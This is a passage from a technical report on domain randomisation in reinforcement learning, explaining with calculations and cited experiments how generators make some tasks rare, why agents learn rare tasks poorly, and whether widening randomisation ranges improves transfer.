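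One of these generators makes race tracks by drawing a smooth curve through 12 random control points. It enlarges a small central region to the size of the whole track and pushes every point outside that region to the edge, so only points inside the region keep their relative positions. The region covers 1/32 of the track area. If the points fall evenly over that area, 31 out of 32 end up on the edge. All 12 points are then on the edge in 68% of tracks, and only about one track in 185 has three or more points in the interior. The resulting tracks have little curvature, even though every control point starts at a random position.

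### Sums

In GridNav, another of Costales and Nikolaidis's test environments, an agent starts in the middle of a grid and searches for a hidden goal. In the altered version, the goal's vertical position depends on *k* numbers called genes, each of which is −1, 0 or 1. The generator adds the genes and scales the sum down to fit the grid. If the three values are equally likely, using more genes places more of the goals near the middle.

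This happens because independent draws tend to cancel. A single gene has a variance of 2/3, so the sum of *k* genes has a standard deviation of √(2*k*/3), while its range grows in proportion to *k*. With 24 genes, the standard deviation is 4 and the range is −24 to 24. Of the roughly 282 billion ways to set 24 genes, about 28 billion add up to 0 and exactly one adds up to 24.

If every sum were equally likely, about half of the goals would lie in the outer half of the range, where the sum is more than *k*/2 away from 0. The actual shares are much smaller:

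| Number of genes | Share of levels in the outer half |
|---|---|
| 4 | 12% |
| 8 | 4.8% |
| 16 | 0.79% |
| 24 | 0.14% |

The share for 24 genes rises to 0.34% if sums of exactly 12 and −12 count as part of the outer half. These figures are for the sum before scaling. The generator scales by floor division, which divides and then rounds down, and the rounding can matter as much as the adding. Suppose the grid has five rows, numbered −2 to 2, and the generator divides the sum by 12. All sums from −24 to −13 lead to the bottom row, which gets 0.07% of the goals. Only a sum of 24 leads to the top row, which gets one goal in 282 billion.

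Ordinary generators often add up random choices, although the GridNav example is contrived. Suppose a program builds a trail from 24 pieces, each of which turns 15 degrees left, turns 15 degrees right or goes straight, with equal probability. The total change of direction is then the GridNav sum times 15 degrees, and it exceeds 180 degrees in only 0.14% of episodes. Left and right turns are equally common, but a robot trained on these trails almost never practises a long spiral. Averaging has the same effect. If each piece has its own random roughness, trails that are rough from start to finish are rare.

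Independent draws are sometimes harmless or even right, because real trails wind back and forth too. They become a problem when they leave out a common cause that makes the values agree in deployment, such as the spiral shape of a parking garage ramp, which makes every turn go the same way.

### Conjunctions

Some features appear only if several conditions hold at once. With independent draws, their probabilities multiply. A feature that needs *k* fair binary switches to be on has a probability of

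$$P(\text{all }k\text{ switches on})=2^{-k}$$

which is one in 1,024 for ten switches and about one in a million for twenty. The heavy, weak robot on a slippery floor in the first section was a conjunction of three draws with a probability of a tenth each.

Costales and Nikolaidis altered the task generator of Alchemy, a game in which the agent uses potions to transform stones. Each stone has a hidden state with three coordinates, each 0 or 1, and is most valuable at (1,1,1). In the altered generator, each starting coordinate is a conjunction of eight binary genes, so it is 1 only if all eight genes are 1. If each gene is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a coordinate starts at 1 with probability 1/256. About 98.8% of stones therefore start at (0,0,0), and one in 16.8 million starts at (1,1,1).

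Costales and Nikolaidis describe this setting inconsistently. They also mention a version with two genes per coordinate, where a 1 would appear a quarter of the time. One caption places the early stones near (1,1,1). The calculation here uses their stated rule with eight genes.

Ordinary software can also introduce conjunctions that are easy to miss. The 2025 version of Isaac Lab randomises a robot's friction by creating a list of materials and assigning one at random to each part of the robot's surface. The feet of a walking robot can therefore have different friction values. Suppose that a four-legged robot has one such part per foot and that "slippery" means the lowest tenth of the range. All four feet would be slippery, as they are on an icy floor, in about one episode in 10,000. If the program drew one value for the floor instead, this would happen in one episode in ten. An engineer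 who read only the friction range in the settings could not tell which method the program used.

Designers usually draw each parameter independently. *TDC* (2026), which covers robot arms that wipe whiteboards and do other tasks involving contact, describes drawing all parameters independently at the start of each episode. Even so, its program links two values that belong together, the camera's horizontal and vertical focal lengths, by adding the same random offset to both.

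*Player-1* goes further by using one random quantile to set four values, the lightness and saturation of the background and the strength of two kinds of light. A quantile of 0.1 puts each setting at the point below which a tenth of its distribution lies. All four are therefore in their lowest tenth in one episode out of ten, compared with one in 10,000 if they were drawn independently. However, mixed cases, such as a pale background under dim light, are now outside the support. Linking the settings is an improvement only if they also vary together in deployment.

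### Counting settings and claiming uniformity

Researchers often describe the variety of their training by the number of different environments, but that number can be large even when nearly all the tasks are the same. Of the 16.8 million ways to set the genes of one Alchemy stone, 16.6 million produce the same stone. Costales and Nikolaidis compared their own method with two that choose levels by the agent's performance. All three went through roughly the same number of distinct gene settings, but the stones were much less varied under the two they compared it with.

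A similar gap exists in a collection of tasks that nobody designed to be difficult. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Replicate What Varies*, examined LIBERO-plus, a set of variations on simulated tasks for robot arms, because they wanted to save memory by storing shared parts only once. The 16,170 task records in LIBERO-plus need only 5,855 different compiled models, the physics engine's descriptions of a scene. The 4,000 records that vary the instruction's wording need just 21 models, all of which also occur elsewhere. Three quarters of the variants change only the lighting, the wording or the background texture.

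Diversity always refers to some feature, so it has to be measured by counting that feature's values, not the number of models. Two models that differ only in the colour of a table count as two, even if colour is irrelevant to the task. Similarly, 4,000 wordings add variety for a robot that has to understand instructions, but not for one that has to cope with unfamiliar objects.

Counting values is still not enough, because some may hardly ever occur. A better measure is the effective number of values,

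$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_v P_\varphi(v)\,\ln P_\varphi(v)\Big)$$

which equals the number of values if all are equally likely and approaches 1 if one of them dominates. The Alchemy stones have eight possible starting states but an effective number of 1.08. For the GridNav sum with 24 genes, the effective number is about 16.5 out of 49. That sounds tolerable, yet the outer half of the range still gets only 0.14% of the levels. An overall measure of diversity can't replace a check of the particular values that deployment needs.

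Training can also include less variety than the stated range implies. The physics engine under Isaac Lab allows at most 64,000 different materials, so the software draws its list of materials once, at the start, and reuses it for the whole run. If the list has 64 materials, there is a 53% chance that none of them falls in a given hundredth of the friction range, in which case those friction values never occur in that run.

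A uniform draw can produce any distribution of a single number, so the word "uniform" alone doesn't tell us how often each task is sampled. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the desired distribution gives to values up to *x*. If the generator draws a parameter *u* uniformly between 0 and 1 and returns the smallest *x* for which *F*(*x*) is at least *u*, the results have exactly the desired distribution. A generator that produces ice once in a million levels can therefore be uniform in its own parameter. To work out how often a robot will practise on ice, we need to know which parameter the program draws uniformly and what the generator does with it.

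## Why does an agent learn a rarely sampled task badly?

Suppose a generator produces a certain task once in 10,000 episodes and the trained agent fails at it. The best policy under the training objective may fail at this task. The failure may instead be a mistake that lowers the average return too little for training to correct. Or the agent may have met the task so rarely that random variation obscured the learning signal from those episodes. More training, memory and oversampling each help with some of these causes but not others.

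### Two levels that look the same

A robot stands in front of two closed doors and has to choose one. In level A, the left door earns 1 point and the right door 0. In level B, it is the other way round. Training produces A with probability 1 − *p* and B with probability *p*, and nothing the robot observes before choosing differs between them. A policy can therefore only fix the probability *q* of going left. Its average return is

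$$J(q)=(1-p)\,q+p\,(1-q)=p+(1-2p)\,q$$

If *p* is below one half, 1 − 2*p* is positive and the average is highest at *q* = 1. The best policy therefore always goes left, which earns 1 in level A and 0 in level B. It fails completely in B whether *p* is 0.49 or 0.0001. A robot that tossed a coin would earn 0.5 on average in either level, but it would score lower in training than one that always goes left.

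In the example, the policy with the best possible average earns nothing on level B, even though level B is inside the support. This contradicts a common expectation, stated in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), that a policy will be able to perform in the target environment if the randomisation covers the target's true dynamics.

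A larger reward in level B can reverse the choice. If the right door there earns *w* points instead of 1, going right is better on average when *pw* exceeds 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.01, *w* has to be above 99.

As with the lever machine, the conflict also disappears if the robot has a memory and enough tries in the same level. With 1,000 tries, it can go left once and, if that earns nothing, use the other door from then on. This loses one point in B and none in A. Engineers can also train a policy that takes the hidden parameters as inputs, then estimate those parameters from past observations in deployment. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) describes this approach as common. Neither approach helps a robot that gets only one try and has no clue about which level it is in.

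### A failure that costs almost nothing

Often one policy could do well on both the common tasks and the rare one, but training can still produce a policy that fails at the rare task. If returns lie between 0 and 1, total failure there lowers the average by at most *p*, as in the earlier bound for imperfect optimisation, so an optimiser may never correct it.

At *p* = 0.0001, if episode returns have a standard deviation of 0.3, it takes about 36 million episodes for this drop to exceed twice the standard error of the average return. Running the rare task on its own would reveal a total failure within a few episodes.

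The incentive to improve on the rare task is just as small. Most of the algorithms in this report follow the gradient of the average return, the direction in which a small change to the network's weights raises that average fastest. The rare task's own gradient is multiplied by *p* before it is added to this overall gradient. With a fixed learning rate and a steady gradient, a task with *p* = 0.0001 would contribute as much over the bicycle robot's 16,000 updates as 1.6 updates devoted entirely to it.

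Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning*, found an agent that performed very well on average but poorly on rare tasks. In one test, the agent stands in a simulated room with three objects and must lift the one named in the instruction. The objects come from a set of 50, and the frequency of the object with rank *x* is proportional to 1/*x*³. The agent's score under the training distribution was almost perfect, but on the ten rarest objects it behaved correctly less than 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Under this sampling rule, one of those ten is named in roughly one training episode in 1,800, so failing at all of them would lower the training score by less than 0.06 percentage points.

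Part of the drop may come from the test itself, which puts three rare objects in the room together. In training, a rare object almost always stood beside two common ones, so the agent could have found it by elimination. Still, agents trained on uniformly drawn situations did substantially better across these environments, so the tasks were learnable. Changes to the learning objective and the memory brought moderate gains, as did extra training on the agent's own observations without rewards.

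### Batches without the rare task

A learning algorithm estimates the true gradient from a batch of episodes, which may not include the rare task. If each level has probability *p* of containing the task, the probability that none of *N* independently drawn levels contains it is (1 − *p*)^*N*. For *p* = 0.0001 and *N* = 2,048, that is about 81%.

| Probability of the task | Most that failure can cost (returns from 0 to 1) | Batches of 2,048 that miss the task | Expected visits in 16,000 batches |
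|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | almost none | 327,680 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 13% | 32,768 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 81% | 3,277 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 98% | 328 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 99.8% | 33 |

A rarely sampled task is hard to learn because the gradient estimate varies so much from batch to batch. The estimate is still right on average, because the batches that contain the task overrepresent it and so offset the empty ones. Empty batches don't by themselves prevent learning, since more than 3,000 visits may be plenty for a simple skill.

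Consider a single weight of the network, and let *Y* be the gradient estimate that one episode gives for it. In a rare episode, *Y* has mean *g* and standard deviation *s*. Suppose the agent has already learned the common tasks, so that in the other episodes *Y* has mean zero and standard deviation σ. The mean of *Y* over all episodes is then *pg*, which is the signal that training should follow. The mean of *Y*² is *p*(*g*² + *s*²) + (1 − *p*)σ². Subtracting the squared mean gives the variance for one episode, and dividing by *N* gives the variance of the batch average:

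$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[p(1-p)\,g^2+p\,s^2+(1-p)\,\sigma^2\Big]$$

The term with *g*² comes from the chance that the task turns up too often or too seldom in the batch. The others come from variation within rare episodes and within common ones. What matters is the size of the noise compared with the signal, so divide by (*pg*)²:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)}{(pg)^2}=\frac{1-p}{Np}+\frac{s^2}{Np\,g^2}+\frac{(1-p)\,\sigma^2}{Np^2g^2}$$

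Making the task ten times rarer multiplies the noise variance, relative to the squared signal, by about ten for rare episodes and about a hundred for common ones. If the task has probability *p* = 0.0001 and each batch contains *N* = 2,048 episodes, random variation in how often the task appears produces noise with a standard deviation 2.2 times the signal. If the noise in each common episode is as large as the rare task's gradient (σ = *g*), the common episodes add noise 221 times the signal. Small steps average out noise over many updates, but even over 16,000 batches, or 33 million episodes, the noise from common episodes would still be 1.7 times the signal.

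Engineers can reduce some of this noise. Policy-gradient algorithms compare each return with a baseline, a prediction of the return the agent would get anyway, usually from a second network called the critic. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (2018) uses a small grid world to show that a baseline with access to the environment's random inputs lowers the gradient's variance in proportion to the variance of those inputs. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025) gives the critic the environment parameters for the same reason. The algorithm then no longer credits an action for a return that was high only because the level was easy, but the critic can't make up for rare episodes that never took place.

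### Rare events that matter for the average

To study noise and small incentives without the conflict of the two doors, an experimenter needs a rare case that lowers or raises the return so much that the best average policy has to deal with it. Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues at Oxford and Inria (2016) call such cases significant rare events. Their paper, *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, proposes a method for them called ALOQ. It fits a statistical model that predicts the return from the policy and the simulator setting. At each step it picks a promising policy, then the setting whose simulation will most reduce the uncertainty about that policy's average return. It still weights each setting by its true probability when computing the average.

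One test used a simulated arm with three joints that has to bring its tip close to a target. At some angles, the first joint has a 5% risk of breaking, which incurs a large cost. ALOQ reached a median cost of 7.7 over 20 runs. Two standard policy-gradient algorithms, REINFORCE and TRPO, ended at 94.5 and 148.0, although both solved the task when nothing could break. They ran for 10,000 simulated episodes but didn't improve after the first 1,000. A version of ALOQ that drew the settings at random had a median cost of 15.4, but its upper quartile was 102.7.

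The researchers attribute the problem to the policy-gradient algorithms experiencing too few breakages. With five episodes per update and a 5% risk, 77% of updates would contain none. But 10,000 episodes at dangerous angles would contain about 500 breakages, so the agent wasn't short of examples overall. The task is also difficult because the risk is the same 5% at every angle in the dangerous range. Moving the joint slightly within that range doesn't reduce the expected cost of breaking, so the algorithm gets no signal about which way to move it until random exploration crosses the edge. The arm experiment is therefore weaker evidence about rarity than the large differences in cost suggest.

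In a walking test, each of four legs on a six-legged robot had a 10% chance of being shortened and a 5% chance of being missing. This gives 81 combinations, and the robot had only a 52% chance of being undamaged. ALOQ found a gait with a much higher expected reward than random sampling of the damage did. A gait trained for damage to the two rear legs also worked on the physical robot.

ALOQ can't handle policies with thousands of weights, so *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Paul, Osborne and Whiteson, 2019; first posted in 2018) keeps an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm and changes only the simulator settings it learns from. Before each update, the method chooses the sampling distribution that it predicts will lead to the best true average afterwards. It bases this prediction on a "fingerprint", a short statistical summary of the states the current policy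 visits or the actions it takes.

They modified two simulated robots. Half-Cheetah earns reward for running at a speed of 2 in 98% of cases, and in the other 2% for running at 4, with a large bonus. Ant has a 5% chance of damage when it moves faster than 2, which ends the episode with a large penalty. The policy doesn't observe the hidden setting. The medians over ten training runs, all scored with the true probabilities, were:

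| How training chose the hidden setting | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled at its true rate | 1,071 | −1,669 |
| Simulated every possible value, weighted by its true probability | 2,796 | 273 |
| Drew a new random rate for each update | 2,133 | 576 |
| Fingerprint policy optimisation | 5,464 | 674 |

With sampling at the true rate, Half-Cheetah settled at a speed of about 2 and ignored the bonus, while Ant learned to run too fast. The baseline had access to the hidden setting in all methods, so that access alone was not enough to prevent these failures.

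Simulating every value and weighting it correctly is the most informative comparison, because it removes the chance of missing the rare case without changing the objective. It closed 39% of the gap between ordinary sampling and the fingerprint method on Half-Cheetah and 83% on Ant. The objective can't explain the rest of the gap either, since every score in the table uses the same average and the fingerprint method's policies score higher on it. The optimiser followed a better estimate of the slope and still got stuck at a worse policy, as one might expect when the rare case contributes a fiftieth or a twentieth of that slope. The percentages are rough because they come from ten runs on two robots.

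In Ant, fixing the damage rate at any of five values from 30% to 70% throughout training eventually did about as well as the fingerprint method, so a clever schedule wasn't needed, though learning was slower at first. Oversampling works here because staying slow is the right behaviour at damage rates of both 5% and 50%. In the two-door example, raising the share of level B above one half would only make the robot fail in level A instead.

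### The curse of rarity

Crashes are much rarer than these invented events. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) warned that extremely improbable driving situations could make gradient estimates so variable that training ends with a bad policy. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) argued more generally that most driving data contain so little information about dangerous events that a network has trouble learning from even a large amount of data.

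Their theorem, which Liu and Feng published with a proof in 2024, compares two ways of estimating a gradient from the same samples. One averages all of them. The other counts every uncritical sample as zero. If the uncritical samples contribute nothing on average, both estimates have the same mean, μ. If squared gradients are also equally large, on average, in critical and uncritical samples, then

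$$\mathrm{Var}(Y\,\mathbb 1_B)=p\,\mathbb E[Y^2]-\mu^2\ \le\ p\,\big(\mathbb E[Y^2]-\mu^2\big)=p\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$$

where 𝟙_*B* is 1 for a critical sample and 0 otherwise. At *p* = 0.000001, using all the data thus multiplies the variance by at least a million. Liu and Feng describe the growth as exponential in rarity, but they define rarity as −log₁₀ *p*, so the factor is simply 1/*p*.

Discarding uncritical samples removes the noise that common episodes add in the formula above. But it doesn't produce more rare episodes, so the remaining noise still grows relative to the signal as the task gets rarer.

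The best experimental support comes from training simulated traffic to cause crashes. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues had a network control the eight vehicles nearest to a self-driving car and rewarded it with 20 points per crash. They compared two training runs that differed only in their data. One used all the data, and the other left out uncritical moments, which made up 99.3% of the steps. The network trained on all the data made no progress from the start, while the other learned to cause crashes.

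The same group then built a test environment in which dangerous manoeuvres are far more common than on real roads, and weighted each crash by how likely it would be in natural traffic. Crashes occurred in about 3 of every 1,000 tests instead of 1.6 in 10 million, and the group could estimate the natural crash rate from an average of 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. This is strong evidence that rarity can stop a network from learning. But this network learned to cause crashes, and an uneventful kilometre contains almost no information about how to do that, so the theorem's condition on uncritical data nearly holds. A network learning to drive could still learn a good deal about steering and braking from the same kilometre.

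Later work trained the car itself. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports a 90% improvement in safety performance on a test track after training on near misses as well as crashes. In simulation, near misses are a thousand times as common as crashes. Liu and Feng had argued in 2022 that crashes alone aren't enough, because the network also needs examples of a car getting out of danger. The university's account doesn't give the crash rates behind the 90% or separate the effect of near misses from the effect of more critical data.

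In the same account, Liu describes a "seesaw problem" in which another side of a problem, or an entirely new problem, appears after training on simulated variations of the first. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, likewise warn that fine-tuning on hazardous scenarios can change a network's behaviour in other states. They freeze the original driving network and train a correction that acts only in states from which the car can still return to safety. In simulated city driving, this method cut safety incidents by 48% and largely preserved driving performance.

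### Skills that carry over

Common and rare tasks share the network's weights, so practice on one changes the other. Write *g*_c for the gradient of the common tasks' return and *g*_r for the rare task's. After a small step of size α along the gradient of the average, the return on the rare task changes by approximately

$$\Delta V_{\text{rare}}\approx\alpha\Big[(1-p)\,g_r\cdot g_c+p\,\lVert g_r\rVert^2\Big]$$

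The product *g*_r · *g*_c is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Suppose they are equally long and almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.01. At *p* = 0.0001, training on common tasks still improves the rare task a hundred times as much as the rare episodes do. If the cosine is −0.01, training on common tasks harms the rare task a hundred times as much as the rare episodes improve it. Whether an agent learns a rare task can therefore depend far more on how closely the task resembles common ones than on how often it is sampled.

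Rarity alone therefore doesn't imply failure. Yu and colleagues' humanoid crossed gaps wider than any in its training, even though the probability of sampling them was zero. Chan and colleagues' agent did better than guessing on objects it had rarely seen, because it already knew how to walk up to an object and lift it, and only had to connect a name with a shape. Liu and Feng list better generalisation as one of their remedies, and point out that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours.

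But common tasks help less as the agent masters them. *g*_c shrinks towards zero, and the agent has to learn whatever is special to the rare task from that task's own few episodes. Uncritical data then contribute nothing on average, as the theorem requires. However, Liu and Feng defend their other assumption, equal squared gradients, mainly for the beginning of training, when the weights are still random. For a driver that learns a lot from ordinary roads, the two assumptions may never hold at the same time, in which case the factor 1/*p* is only a rough guide.

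An agent can also carry over habits or goals that are wrong for the rare task. The habit of going left works perfectly in level A but is the sole cause of failure in level B. An agent may also carry over a proxy goal that went unnoticed because it led to the right behaviour in common levels.

### More training, memory and importance sampling

Longer training reduces sampling noise relative to the signal, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes. It may also correct a mistake that reduces reward only slightly, provided the optimiser keeps following a very small gradient, which the two algorithms on the robot arm failed to do. It can't resolve the conflict between the doors, because it only makes the robot more likely to go left.

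An agent with memory can resolve that conflict if it gets the clue in time, but it still has little incentive to learn how. With 1,000 tries per episode, switching doors after a failure gains 999 points in level B. At *p* = 0.0001, this adds a tenth of a point to an average score of almost 1,000. The agent also has to learn to switch from the same few visits to level B, so the sampling noise remains.

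Importance sampling draws the rare task more often and weights its episodes down to compensate. If training draws it with probability *q*, each rare episode gets the weight *p*/*q* and each common one (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The noise from the task turning up too often or too seldom, relative to the signal, becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{Nq}}\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

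With *q* = 0.5, *p* = 0.0001 and *N* = 2,048, the noise from the varying number of rare episodes drops from 2.2 times the signal to 0.022 times. But the noise from common episodes grows by a factor of about 1.4, because the batch contains half as many of them and each counts twice as much. Removing that noise takes a better baseline or a way to leave out uninformative data. The weighted objective is still the original average, so the robot keeps choosing the left door, and total failure on the rare task still lowers that average by only *p*.

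Leaving out the weights makes failure on the rare task count for more in training, but it also changes which policy is best. Methods that select levels by the agent's performance often make this change regardless of how often each level will occur in deployment. If the designer knows that the rare task will have probability *d* in deployment, they can weight rare episodes by *d*/*q* and common ones by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the rare task's probability in training. A robot that will mostly face level B then learns to take the right door, even if the original generator rarely produced that level.

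## Do wider ranges protect the agent?

Designers usually don't know which tasks will matter in deployment, so they can't weight training towards them. The obvious precaution is to randomise over wider ranges. This can bring the deployment conditions into the support of the training distribution, but it also spreads the same amount of practice over more levels. In the experiments so far, widening the ranges somewhat usually helped, but widening them further often reduced performance.

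### Eighteen tasks and four widths

In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of range width on 18 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged walker run or balancing a pole on a cart. They randomised body mass, joint damping, motor strength, friction and limb length by multiplying each by a random factor. They compared no randomisation with four progressively wider sets of ranges, called Narrow, Moderate, Broad and Extensive. The mass factor, for example, ran from 0.85 to 1.15 in Narrow and from 0.5 to 1.8 in Extensive.

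The experiments used three algorithms to train agents. PPO learns only from new episodes of the current policy, SAC stores and reuses old experience, and TD-MPC2 learns a model of the environment and plans with it. All three could benefit from randomisation, and none had a consistent advantage. Most roboticists who randomise use PPO, and the results don't support one possible explanation, that the other two cope badly with randomisation. PPO needed more simulated steps than the others but often reached a good policy in less time, because it ran 2,048 environments in parallel.

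Every trained policy was then tested on the same two sets of 15 environments, with ten episodes in each. The Nominal-Centered set came from the Narrow ranges. In the Shifted set, every parameter came from one of two bands just outside those ranges. For example, the mass factor was between 0.70 and 0.85 or between 1.15 and 1.30. Narrow training never produces these environments, but the Broad and Extensive ranges include all of them.

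Broad and Extensive training did not consistently do best on the Shifted set, although they should have if support were what mattered. On a task where a robotic finger spins an object, Narrow training did well with all three algorithms, even though every Shifted environment was outside its support. On two walking tasks, randomisation helped SAC substantially. For several other pairs of task and algorithm, broader randomisation lowered the return. On the Nominal-Centered set, Narrow training often beat no randomisation, but widening the range further could undo the gain.

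Hamed and colleagues suggest that broad randomisation makes the learning problem harder and leaves less practice for any particular region. Their experiment doesn't separate these two effects. A third possibility is that the agent has to settle on one compromise for all the bodies it encounters, because the standard versions of these algorithms have no memory. More training would help with the first two problems but not with the third.

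The results also come from the best-performing training run in each case. The spread in the published plots therefore reflects differences between test environments, not between training runs, and a small difference between two widths could be due to chance. If wide ranges make training less reliable, reporting only the best run hides that drawback from an engineer who can train only once. All tests took place in simulation. The study does establish that an engineer can't assume good transfer just because the test conditions lie inside the training ranges.

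### How often a wide range produces the test conditions

The following shares show how much practice each setting gives on the test conditions. They are calculated from the table of ranges in Hamed and colleagues' paper, which does not report them. The calculation assumes that the program draws the five factors independently.

A Broad draw falls in the Shifted region only if all five factors land in their outer bands. These bands cover 50% of the Broad range for mass, 46.7% for damping, 50% for motor strength, 40% for friction and 66.7% for length. Multiplying these shares gives a 3.1% chance that a draw falls in the region.

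| Training range | All five factors in the nominal region | All five in the shifted region |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100% | 0% |
| Moderate | 15.3% | 0.21% |
| Broad | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Extensive | 0.16% | 0.19% |

Of 2,048 environments running in parallel, about 64 would be in the Shifted region with Broad ranges, but only about 4 with Extensive ones. Extensive training samples this region no more often than Moderate training does, although Moderate ranges reach only about 1% of its volume. Widening the ranges from Broad to Extensive adds no support that the Shifted test needs and cuts coverage to a sixteenth. This weakens the theoretical guarantee, which depends on the probability of sampling levels near the real one.

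Wider ranges can also shift the average. Extensive damping factors run from 0.3 to 3.0, so their average is 1.65, and 74% of the simulated robots have more damping than the original design.

These small shares don't prove that rarity caused the disappointing transfer. With Extensive ranges, each factor on its own lies in its outer bands in 23% to 50% of draws, so an agent gets plenty of practice with a heavy body or a slippery joint. If it can combine what it learned from each, it may not need to see all five changes together. The finger-spinning agents did well even though their share was exactly zero.

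### A humanoid robot and the limits of its simulator

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, compared three widths on TOCABI, a humanoid that is 180 centimetres tall and weighs about 100 kilograms. They measured how far its forward speed strayed from the commanded speed, as a root-mean-square error:

| Ranges | Friction and mass factors | Motor strength | Longest delay | Error in forward speed (m/s) |
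|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8 to 1.2 | ±10% | 5 ms | 0.3452 |
| Reference | 0.6 to 1.4 | ±20% | 10 ms | 0.2013 |
| Wide | 0.4 to 1.6 | ±30% | 15 ms | 0.2651 |

The error was 32% larger with the wide ranges than with the reference ranges, and 71% larger with the narrow ones. The error in sideways walking and turning hardly changed. Cha and colleagues attribute the worse performance with very wide ranges to the policy learning to act cautiously.

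The reference figure matches the result of the test in a second simulator, set to the robot's nominal properties, so the whole comparison probably took place there. If so, the narrowly trained agent did worst even though these were the conditions it had practised most. Two simulators compute contact and motion somewhat differently even when their listed parameters agree, and training on wider ranges may have prepared the agent for that difference.

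The exact optimum deserves little weight. Cha and colleagues had adjusted the reference ranges to balance robustness against accuracy, which favours these ranges in the comparison. The paper's numbers are also hard to reconcile. In another nominal test of standard randomisation, the robot averaged only 0.42 metres per second when commanded to move at 0.8. That implies an error of at least 0.38, nearly twice the figure in the table.

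Their main experiments test differences that the randomised parameters can't express. They put the simulated robot on soft, uneven ground and changed its feet. All three policies trained with the reference ranges fell within six seconds. On hardware, with different feet and extra batteries, the policies trained this way also fell on a thick gym mat.

Their alternative adds a disturbance to the joint torques and to the robot's body. A small neural network computes the disturbance from the robot's current state, and the program gives this network new random weights at the start of each episode. Those weights are environment parameters, so the method is still a kind of domain randomisation, but it can produce forces that no setting of friction or mass would. The policies trained this way kept walking in both tests.

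Cha and colleagues left half of the simulated robots undisturbed, which they found necessary for learning a proper gait. This mixture covers a wider range of conditions while keeping half of all practice free of disturbance, which a single wide uniform range can't do. They didn't test the wide ranges on soft ground, so the experiment doesn't rule out that wider ranges would have helped there too.

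### Widening the ranges during training

An engineer can also let the ranges grow as the agent improves. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, introduced automatic domain randomisation (ADR) at OpenAI. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, explain how it works. Training starts with every parameter almost fixed at a central value. For about half of the training time, the program sets a parameter to the edge of its current range and measures the agent's performance there. If the average performance passes a threshold, the program moves that edge outwards, so each parameter's range grows at its own pace.

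Akkaya and colleagues saw clear signs that the OpenAI policy, which had a memory, learned about its environment while acting. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) describes how the physical hand coped with disturbances absent from training, such as prods from a stuffed giraffe. According to Packt Hub, a technology news site, the hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts, but in only 20% from the hardest scrambles.

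Tiboni and colleagues criticise the method for biasing practice towards the edges of each parameter's range. This bias can help with rare tasks, because extreme values of a single parameter come up far more often than in uniform sampling. Combinations of extremes don't benefit in the same way, because the method evaluates each parameter separately.

Their own method, DORAEMON, adjusts all parameters together. The engineer supplies a rule for what counts as success in an episode and a minimum success rate α, which Tiboni and colleagues set to one half. Training then repeats these steps:

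1. The program draws *K* sets of parameters from the current distribution *P* and runs an episode with each.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy from these episodes. The policy receives a short history of states and actions.
3. The program computes the success rate. If it is at least α, the program looks for the most spread-out distribution that is still close to *P* and on which it expects the success rate to stay at or above α.
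4. If the success rate is below α, the program first looks for a nearby distribution with the highest expected success rate. It widens again only if that distribution reaches α.

In symbols, the widening step is

$$\max_{P'}\ \mathcal H(P')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{P'(\xi_k)}{P(\xi_k)}\,y_k\ \ge\ \alpha,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P'\,\|\,P)\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

Here *y*_k is 1 if episode *k* succeeded and 0 otherwise, and *D*_KL measures how much the new distribution differs from the old one. The fraction allows episodes already collected in training to be reused. If the new distribution would draw a certain friction twice as often as the old one, a success at that friction counts double. The entropy 𝓗 is the continuous version of the logarithm of the effective number of values from the section on parameterisation, and it is largest when the distribution is uniform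 over the full permitted range.

Tiboni and colleagues illustrate DORAEMON with a cart that has to stay in place on a slope of unknown steepness. If its motor can supply a force of half the cart's weight, it can hold its position only on slopes of up to 30 degrees in either direction. With slopes drawn uniformly from −90 to 90 degrees, the task would be impossible in two thirds of episodes. DORAEMON stops widening the range when failures become too common, and in the experiment the agents learned to hold the cart in place on the whole range of slopes where this was possible.

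In a harder test, a robot arm had to push a box with an unknown centre of mass to within 3 centimetres of a target. Tiboni and colleagues randomised 17 parameters, mostly the damping and friction of the arm's joints. They compared DORAEMON with ADR, with fixed ranges and with LSDR, an earlier method that shifts the training distribution to improve results on a reference range:

| Training | Success in simulation | Successes in 30 real runs |
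|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 15.1% | 4 |
| Fixed wide ranges | 0.02% | 0 |
| ADR | 30.5% | 8 |
| LSDR | 37.8% | 14 |
| DORAEMON | 66.6% | 18 |

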